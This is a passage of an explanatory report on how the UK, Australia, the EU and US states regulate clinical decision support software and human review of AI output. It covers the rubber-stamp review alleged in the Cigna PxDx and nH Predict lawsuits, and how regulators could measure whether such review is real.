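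The UK government is considering a new framework. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, describes the Commission as an independent expert body that advises the government. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. The respondents were not a random sample, and they may have disagreed because they found the rules too lax, too slow or unclear.

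The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) announced the Commission's recommendations on 10 September and promised patients faster access to AI with "proportionate safeguards". The recommendations are advisory, so existing regulations remain in force until the government changes them.

### Australia's exemption

Australia has the exemption most similar to the US one. Since February 2021, some decision support software has not needed the entry in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods that other devices must have before they can be supplied. The purpose is to reduce the regulatory burden on lower-risk products, according to an explanatory statement in the Federal Register of Legislation (2020).

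TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*, guidance from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, sets out the original three conditions. The manufacturer must intend the software:

- solely to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional;
- not to directly process or analyse medical images or signals from other devices;
- not to replace a health professional's clinical judgement about diagnosis or treatment.

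All three of the TGA's conditions concern intent, as in the United States, but the TGA strictly interprets the third, that the software must not replace the professional's judgement. The software must refer to the logic, guideline or evidence behind every recommendation, and the professional must be able to verify its accuracy easily. Software fails this condition if it relies on information available only through the software itself. The TGA counts verifying the source of clinical information as part of the professional's judgement, so software that took over this checking could be replacing that judgement.

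Australia and the United States exempt different software. TGA exempts a module that presents treatment options for severe asthma attacks in an emergency department, because it follows a published national guideline and the clinician chooses among the options. FDA would probably regard the same module as time-critical and treat it as a device. But FDA accepts a plain-language summary of a proprietary algorithm, while TGA rules out proprietary analysis in its guidance and says an AI-enabled product "will not meet the exemption criteria".

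An exempt product is still a device in Australia, so it must meet the same basic safety and performance principles as other devices, and TGA can order action such as a recall. The product's supplier, whom Australian law calls the sponsor, must notify TGA within 30 working days of first supplying it and must report adverse events. TGA therefore has a list of exempt products and a way to learn about injuries, neither of which FDA has for non-device CDS. TGA may still hear little about rubber-stamping, because the sponsor can report only what a clinic tells it or what it finds out itself.

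The antibiotic program would not qualify for Australia's exemption if it named a single drug, because the TGA does not count specifying a particular treatment as a recommendation. A version that listed several drugs from a published guideline could qualify if it used no AI, and would then be exempt in both clinic A and clinic B.

### Can a clinician realistically check?

By 2024 the TGA had found problems with the exemption. Its *Proposed clarification of how Clinical Decision Support System software is regulated* (2024) reports that suppliers had notified the TGA of software that might not qualify, and that health professionals worried about products whose performance they might be unable to verify. Regulators and suppliers assumed the professional could do the checking, and in some cases this passed the risk of error to the professional.

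The TGA's most interesting proposal was a new condition that an exempt product would have to display the guidelines, calculations or logic behind its recommendations, and that a professional would have to be able to check them realistically in the setting the product is designed for. This is still a test of design, which a maker could meet before the first sale. But it is more demanding than asking whether an explanation exists, because a forty-page validation report, for example, might be useless in a ten-minute appointment.

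TGA's *Proposed clarification of how Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) software is regulated* reports that all the proposals won majority support and that health professionals asked for more transparency about how to verify outputs during clinical use. TGA then amended the exemption, effective 1 November 2026, according to its *Updated classification rules for certain combination products*. TGA's *NOTIFICATION FORM* now lists five criteria instead of three. The first requires that the maker intend the software to make a recommendation solely to assist a professional's decision.

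The display requirement seems to have survived. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* quotes TGA as saying that an exempt scribe (software that writes up consultations) must show how it generated a recommendation. The quotation does not establish whether the words about realistic verification also survived. It also makes the position of AI less clear, because TGA would have little reason to describe how an AI scribe could be exempt if every AI product failed automatically. *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes* (Lee, 2026), written for the scribe company Lyrebird, notes that TGA is revising its detailed guidance to match the amendments.

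TGA has also begun checking products on the market, and in October 2026 it published a review of 12 widely used scribes. It found that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices. Many suppliers had designed their products for transcription and then added features such as suggested diagnoses. Lee, whose company's scribe was among the 12, points out that promising clinician review does not by itself keep a product outside the device definition. TGA did not test safety or performance, so the review does not show how well doctors check the scribes' notes.

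A systematic review that TGA had not yet begun in mid-2026 is more relevant to the reviewer's role. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, lists among the agency's upcoming work a review of decision support software notified as exempt. TGA could use it to find products that never met the exemption criteria. It would be less likely to uncover a clinic B, because TGA, like FDA, does not regulate clinical practice.

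### The case for a clinician-in-the-loop exemption

Some Australian developers think the TGA asks too much of the software and gives too little credit to the clinician. In The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, Bert Pruim, a dermatologist who runs a company that sells practice management software, argues that AI software should be eligible for the exemption if a clinician supervises it. He cites industry estimates that assessing and registering each new feature may take 12 to 16 months.

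His main argument is that opacity alone should not disqualify AI, because doctors accept advice from colleagues without knowing how their brains produced it. This has some merit, since an explanation can be clear and wrong, and the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues showed that relevant-looking citations can make wrong answers more persuasive. But a doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions and usually knows something about their training and record. Supervision would have to provide a substitute for that knowledge.

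Pruim would require software to label AI output, let clinicians change or delete it, collect their feedback, and record both the suggestion and the final decision. Clinic B could meet all these requirements even if its doctors approved everything without reading it. Pruim compares his proposal to his car's supervised self-driving mode, in which a camera monitors his face and warns him if he looks away, but his proposed exemption includes no equivalent of the camera. The records would still be valuable, because anyone who checked them could see the 99% acceptance rate. Neither the US exemption nor Australia's published criteria clearly require such records.

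### How a device becomes high-risk under the AI Act

Medical software that uses AI also falls under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a product law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the MDR, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Neither condition refers to a human reviewer. Rule 11 puts nearly all medical software in Class IIa or above, where the MDR requires an outside assessment, so nearly all AI software that is a device is also high-risk.

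Article 6(3) exempts AI systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can rely on it if, for instance, a system performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, or improves the result of work that a human has already completed. Systems that profile individuals can't qualify. A maker of decision support might reasonably hope that its product is exempt if the doctor using it makes up her own mind.

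The exception in Article 6(3), though, applies only to systems that the Act lists by use in Annex III. Devices become high-risk under Article 6(1) instead. Some medical software is on the Annex III list, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The provider of such a system could invoke the exception for that listing, but if the system were also a Class IIa device, it would still be high-risk under Article 6(1). The exception is more useful for software outside device law, such as a program that checks whether applications for publicly funded care are complete.

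The Commission's proposal on device law could change this in two ways. A program that moved down to Class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would no longer meet Article 6(1)'s second condition. Medical Device Network also reports that the proposal would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk scope altogether. The proposal could therefore remove both the notified body's assessment and the AI Act's oversight requirements for some programs that clinicians are expected to review.

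### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must enable these overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any given situation not to use the system or to override its output. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

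This requirement is similar to FDA's Criterion 4, since both are about what the product enables a person to do. But under the US exemption, enabling review helps to take software out of device regulation, while under the AI Act it is one more duty for a product that is already regulated.

Article 26 extends the duty to the deployer, the organisation using the system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Clinic B might be breaching this duty if it gave its doctors too little time to read the recommendations. But the Act does not set a minimum review time or a detection rate, and a clinic could show training certificates for doctors who approve every recommendation.

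Being aware of automation bias may not help much. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice misled even physicians who had trained in evaluating AI output. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how many errors the training prevented.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It gives hospitals and manufacturers more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices. Until then, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 binds the maker of an AI-based antibiotic program or the clinics that use it.

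### When a human signature does not count

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses human review through patients' rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on health data, it needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

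A company can't avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it, according to guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed the guidelines. They say human oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

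This is an actual-review test in nearly the sense used here. An organisation does not meet it just by intending its staff to think for themselves. The guidelines set no threshold, but the authorities expect organisations to assess and record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, so the authorities at least have a record to inspect.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, six years after Snitem, the Court of Justice decided a case about which organisation makes the "decision" when one produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from the agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it described the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information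 and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal of a loan. The Court of Justice also worried that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency and the lender might not know enough about the calculation to explain it.

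Software makers often describe their products as SCHUFA did, as information that someone else uses to decide. The judgment shows that a court can look past that description to how the information is usually used. It is less certain how the judgment applies to medicine, and no known judgment extends it to clinical decision support. A clinic that runs a program on its own patients' data is normally responsible for both the recommendation and the prescription, so there may be no gap in responsibility between two organisations to close. The analogy would be stronger for a company that scored patients itself and sold the scores to hospitals.

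Frequent agreement would also be weaker evidence in medicine. A doctor who has examined the patient can reach the same answer independently, which is hard for a lender who has only a score and a few details about an applicant.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has put the idea behind the European guidelines into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that treat a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

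The Act is more permissive than the EU's rule in other ways. Organisations can now make many significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. But Parliament kept tighter limits on decisions based on health data, so clinics gain less from this freedom than lenders do. The Act also lets the government specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could presumably use that power to decide whether a doctor's signature is enough.

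Under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, already expected reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and be able to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and the organisation can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

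Australia will soon require disclosure about a wider range of decisions, and the duty won't depend on whether the human's role was a token one. According to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in software that makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions with significant effects on people. Even small health service providers are covered. The Australian privacy regulator expects the duty to apply to machine-learning outputs used in such decisions unless humans exercise extensive oversight and control. A patient would learn that the clinic uses such software, but these provisions would not give them a right to have someone reconsider the prescription.

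### What these rules would mean for clinic B

Suppose both clinics were in the EU or Britain and a patient of each complained to a data protection authority. Clinic A could show that its doctors read the reasons and change 12% of the recommendations, which would probably be enough to show meaningful involvement, even if many of the changes were mistakes. Clinic B would have to explain its four-second approvals. If its doctors examine each patient and choose a drug before opening the program, their involvement is meaningful and the approval is only a formality. But the authority could well find that the program decides alone if they approve whatever appears without examining anyone.

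The patient would still have to show that the decision affected her significantly. The European guidelines cite access to health services as an example of a significant matter, but a choice between two equally good antibiotics for a minor infection might not qualify. Prescribing penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy almost certainly would qualify. Clinic B would then need explicit consent or a suitable law to justify using her health data this way. It would probably have neither, because it believed its doctors were deciding.

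Under data protection law, the authority could order the clinic where the review failed to change its procedure, or could fine it. FDA has no such power over a clinic. The individual remedy is weaker. A patient who watches a doctor sign a prescription has little reason to suspect that no human considered it, and she may have finished the tablets by the time she obtains human intervention. The law also requires the reviewer to be involved, but not to catch errors. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who judged every cited passage and caught 34% of the errors, would easily meet that requirement.

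None of this would change the product's status under device law. In the EU, and probably in Britain, the program would already be a device in both clinics before anyone complained. If clinic B were in Australia and used a version that met the exemption criteria, its doctors' conduct would not by itself end the exemption. An EU authority that ruled against clinic B could make it stop prescribing in this way, while the manufacturer kept selling the same program to clinic A under the same classification.

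## How has US law treated rubber-stamp review in insurance and patient care?

The best-documented American allegations of rubber-stamping come from health insurance, where the professional is approving a refusal to pay rather than approving a treatment. Many states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had made that review very quick.

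### Cigna's PxDx

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable. A program compares incoming claims with the list. If the diagnosis matches, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise, the program marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The matching doesn't require sophisticated AI, since a lookup table could do it.

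Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that average, but the number of denials alone is hard to reconcile with careful review. One director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. A doctor working only on those claims for eight hours every weekday would have had less than ten seconds for each.

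Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care, because the review takes place after the test. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, filed in court in May 2025, Cigna said its directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim, and approve the denial if they agree. The company also says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

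Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed its denials, but defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right about the claims, many of the denials may have been correct even though nobody reviewed them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so it had little chance of finding out which denials were wrong. In 2014, its staff calculated that adding one nerve test to the list would let Cigna deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

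Nick van Terheyden, a physician and the patient in ProPublica's main example, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, an odd reason given that the test was what found it. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently considered the records and still got it wrong, so a more thorough review by the insurer would not necessarily have helped.

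### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023, relying on two texts that require a human decision. Their plan documents said that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary, and a California statute allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they approved or rejected each denial.

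In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected that argument. Cigna read the plan as letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, even under the most deferential standard of review. On the statute, he added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

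The ruling comes close to a test of actual review, because the judge considered what the doctor had allegedly done and not just the signature. But at this stage he had to accept the members' allegations as true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors actually worked. He decided that Cigna would have broken its promise and the statute if they worked as alleged.

The judge looked at evidence on only one point, whether Cigna had used PxDx to deny the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely conceals the role of PxDx but had no evidence of this, so those three could not pursue the claims about sham review. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, did have a letter that mentioned PxDx. He says he learned what Cigna was doing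 only from the ProPublica article, five years after his claim was denied.

The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, so the remaining dispute is about how Cigna reviewed claims, regardless of whether it owed anyone money. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and they were sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million Cigna members. Cigna's answer is due in January 2027 under the parties' proposed schedule, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

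### Two lawsuits over nH Predict

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* and *Barrows v. Humana* are lawsuits about the use of nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled people. nH Predict, a program from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

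The main complaint here is that reviewers were not free to disagree, more than that they were too quick. HEALTH CARE un-covered, written by an industry critic, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. The plaintiffs in the Humana case allege that the company disciplines and fires employees who depart from the prediction. A reviewer in that position might read the whole file carefully and still be a rubber stamp, because her assessment could not change the result.

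UnitedHealthcare denies this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make its coverage decisions, and that staff use the tool to suggest services and help families plan the next step in a patient's care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be almost anything. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports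 that the plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that no patient completes the process and becomes free to sue. If so, some of the reversals were tactical and are poor evidence that the original denials were wrong.

Neither set of plaintiffs could simply sue over the denials, because federal Medicare law overrides most state-law claims against these plans and members who dispute a benefit decision must first go through Medicare's own appeals. Both courts allowed some claims because those claims were about a promised process. In February 2025 the Minnesota judge allowed two contract claims against UnitedHealth, reasoning that he could resolve them just by reading the insurance documents. He later confirmed that these claims cover only breaches of the plan's own terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group,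 Inc* (2025).

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky went further in August 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* described the members' complaint as that they had paid premiums for an individual assessment and got an assessment by AI. They could prove that without showing that any particular denial was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that claims for fraud and unjust enrichment also survived.

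These lawsuits therefore depend on what the insurers promised. If an insurer's plan documents said that software might determine the length of a patient's stay, the insurer would be much harder to sue on these grounds, even if its doctors did little or no review.

The most important order on evidence so far came in the Minnesota case on 9 March 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in an *Order* (2026) on what UnitedHealth had to disclose. The court granted at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include records of the tool's development goals and of whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement, according to HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). Chipman and Graham (2026),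 in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, trace the order to plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The designer's intent thus matters even in a lawsuit about conduct, because if the company built the tool to override doctors, that is some evidence that the tool did override them.

In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. They may lose even if they prove that the review was a sham, because UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents people from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defence years too late, but on 1 September the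 U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer without deciding whether the defence is sound.

Neither case is near a verdict. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the Lokken plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class status. Under that order, the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027, but these dates may have moved since September. The plaintiffs in the Humana case had until 15 October 2026 to seek class status, and the Kentucky court's *Order* (2026) allows both sides to argue the question until April 2027.

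### What Medicare Advantage plans must do

Since January 2024, federal rules have addressed the practice alleged in these two cases more directly. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), a plan must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, as well as Medicare's coverage criteria. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told plans in a February 2024 memo that they may use an algorithm to help make these decisions. In the memo's example, a plan may predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it can't end her coverage based on that prediction alone. The example closely fits nH Predict, though the memo does not mention it.

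A separate rule, 42 CFR 422.566(d), requires a physician or other appropriate health care professional to review a plan's decision before the plan denies care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer needs a current licence and expertise in a field appropriate to the service, though not necessarily the same specialty as the patient's doctor. CMS sets no minimum time for this review and does not define what it consists of. It defines independence only for the next stage, when a patient asks the plan to reconsider and someone who was not involved in the first decision must do so.

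When a plan ends coverage of nursing home or rehabilitation care and the patient makes a fast-track appeal to an outside reviewer, the plan has the burden of proving that ending coverage was correct. It doesn't have to show that its own professional reviewed the case properly. The patient can therefore win without proving that the review was a sham, but a plan that conducted a sham review can still win if the denial was correct. CMS, which can audit and fine plans, is mainly responsible for making sure they follow their review procedures.

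### State laws on insurers' reviewers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, specifies how a human must review care before denying it, while the older provision at issue in the Cigna case specified only who could deny it. Under SB 1120, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional may do so, "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Other states have since passed similar laws.

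| Law | In force from | What it requires | Time or independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A professional reviews and considers the recommendation, history and circumstances | Neither defined |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" | Neither defined |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not replace the health care provider's role in the decision | Neither defined |
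| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | Software may not be the sole basis for a denial | Neither defined |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director individually reviews each denial | Independent judgement required; no minimum time |

Nebraska's wording is probably the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an insurer can cite the doctor's signature as a second basis for the denial. European data protection authorities rejected much the same reading of the word "solely". Texas's wording is the hardest to satisfy. If a program picks out the claims to be denied, it arguably makes part of the decision, and a doctor's later approval might not cure that.

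Arizona law comes closest to defining an independent review. It requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. PxDx, as the former employees describe it, would fail that test because directors who saw only a list of mismatched claims had nothing else to rely on. Cigna would answer that the directors also had the coverage policy. Arizona's courts may have to decide whether a company's own policy counts as another source of recommendations or as the standard that the doctor is supposed to apply.

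None of these laws clearly requires an insurer to prove that each review was real. They mostly give regulators access instead. California's regulators can inspect the software, the Texas insurance commissioner can audit how a company uses it, and Maryland insurers must report whether they used such a tool to reach an adverse decision. State law also leaves out many patients, because it largely doesn't reach Medicare Advantage and federal benefits law shields employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

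### When a clinician has "read and reviewed" a message

FDA exempts decision support based on what its maker intends the clinician to do, whereas the exemption in California's law on patient messages depends on what the clinician does. Under that law, AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice isn't needed if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

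The statute does not define reading or reviewing. Reviewing presumably means more than reading, since the legislature used both words, but it could mean anything from checking the tone to comparing each claim with the patient's record. The provider does not have to be the patient's own doctor or know anything about her condition. Edits to a draft would not show whether anyone had checked the medical content, and a good draft may need no edits.

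Nobody routinely checks whether anyone read the message. The law doesn't require the clinic to keep a record of the review or to file anything. The patient can't tell either, because a message that a doctor reviewed arrives without a notice, and so does one that a clinic sent unread in breach of the law. The bodies that license facilities and doctors enforce the law, and they would probably have to start from a complaint.

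However, a clinic has little to gain by pretending that its doctors read the drafts, because if they have no time to do so, it can comply with AB 3030 by adding two sentences to each message. A software maker that loses FDA's exemption takes on all the duties of a device manufacturer. An actual-review test is easier to accept when failing it has only minor consequences, so AB 3030 may be weak evidence of how well such a test would work for medical devices.

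Two other states require review without offering an exemption in return. Since September 2025, SB 1188 in Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations provided that, among other requirements, they review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The legislature relied on those standards to determine how thorough the review must be. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are higher for knowing violations than for negligent ones.

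Illinois has regulated AI in psychotherapy since August 2025. A therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself, and AI may generate treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act lists actions that do not count as a client's consent to the use of AI, such as accepting general terms of use, or hovering over or closing a piece of content. It has no similar list for a therapist's review, although a therapist can just as easily approve a treatment plan without reading it.

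Unlike FDA, these states can act against the clinician. None is known to have done so over AI output that someone approved without reading, though the laws are recent and a settlement could have gone unnoticed.

### Proving that a review was a sham

The public learned about PxDx because Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how quickly they had cleared their cases, and someone let reporters see it. A denial letter gives the patient only a doctor's name. The vague wording of his denial made Van Terheyden suspect that nobody had looked at his case, but he could hardly have proved it from the letter. Companies that don't measure their reviewers' speed, or whose employees are more discreet, may never face such a lawsuit.

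Even with the spreadsheet, Cigna can defend the speed of its reviews. It can say that its doctors worked quickly because the research had gone into the coverage policy, and that comparing one code with one rule takes no time. That is a fair point about speed, but a doctor who only compares codes is not judging whether this patient needed the test, which is the judgement the plan documents appear to promise. The former employees' statement that directors saw no patient records may therefore matter more than the 1.2 seconds, because a court doesn't need to settle how long a proper review takes in order to conclude that a doctor did not consider a file she never opened.

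Regulators and politicians have mostly commented without inside knowledge of how insurers review claims. The Maryland Insurance Administration, when asked about Cigna's PxDx software, wrote that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" its output. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, wrote to Cigna in 2023. About 80% of denials in one set of appeals had been overturned, and she suggested that, if that was any guide, PxDx was leaving policyholders to pay for care their insurance should cover, as ProPublica also reported. Both statements depended on facts that only Cigna had.

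The three lawsuits have been running for about three years, and no court has yet found that a particular doctor failed to review a particular claim. Members must first show that the software was used on their claims, which three of the Cigna plaintiffs could not do. The plaintiffs have also had to obtain the evidence from the companies, and only after persuading a judge that their legal claims could proceed. European and British data protection authorities can start from a better position because they expect an organisation to be able to show that its human involvement is meaningful.

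## How could a regulator tell whether review is real?

To apply an actual-review test, a regulator would need evidence it could collect routinely, without relying on leaks. Decision support software can easily record whether a doctor accepts a recommendation, how long she has it open, what she changes and whether she opens the explanation. These records are only indirect evidence of review. To measure how many errors doctors catch, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, either by planting errors or by asking other clinicians to re-examine the cases.

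### Acceptance rate

If a program is right in 99% of cases, a perfect reviewer accepts 990 of 1,000 recommendations, while a doctor who approves everything without checking accepts all 1,000. Their acceptance rates differ by only one percentage point. A careless doctor could also match the perfect reviewer's rate by accepting all ten errors and rejecting ten good recommendations. In a small sample, the difference may disappear. The program has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, and a perfect reviewer would then accept every recommendation too.

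A doctor's acceptance rate is more informative when the software is often wrong. If a program is wrong in 20% of cases and a doctor accepts 99% of its recommendations, then in 1,000 cases she rejects only 10 recommendations and catches at most 10 of the 200 errors. But the regulator has to know the program's error rate to work this out.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove careful review either, because the software may often be wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 84% of them. A chest radiologist who examined the discrepant cases agreed with the original report in all but two.

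Averages can also hide differences in how carefully people in one workplace review different cases. In Britain, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weighed up the scores and responses of successful candidates but rejected low-scoring ones with a click. Doctors might similarly think hard about complicated patients but accept the software's output for routine ones with little thought.

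The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, but only as a starting point for further investigation. That seems about right, because a doctor who has never disagreed with a mediocre program deserves a closer look, but the count alone can't show how she reviewed its output.

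### Time per case

A timer records how long the doctor took to respond to a recommendation. Very short times can at least show that the doctor didn't read the explanation. At 240 words a minute, a doctor reads 16 words in four seconds, so the doctors in clinic B can't have read a 100-word explanation in that time. They may still have examined the patient and chosen a drug before opening the program. A regulator can conclude even less from long times, because the timer keeps running while the doctor does other things, such as answering the phone.

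The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that human intervention becomes less meaningful as reviewers get less time, but that no single length of time is ideal in every context. It also asks how many cases each reviewer assesses per day and whether there is a minimum number. Workload may be better evidence than recorded review times. A clinic that expects 300 approvals an hour allows only 12 seconds for each, so it can't attribute the short reviews to one doctor's haste.

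### Edits

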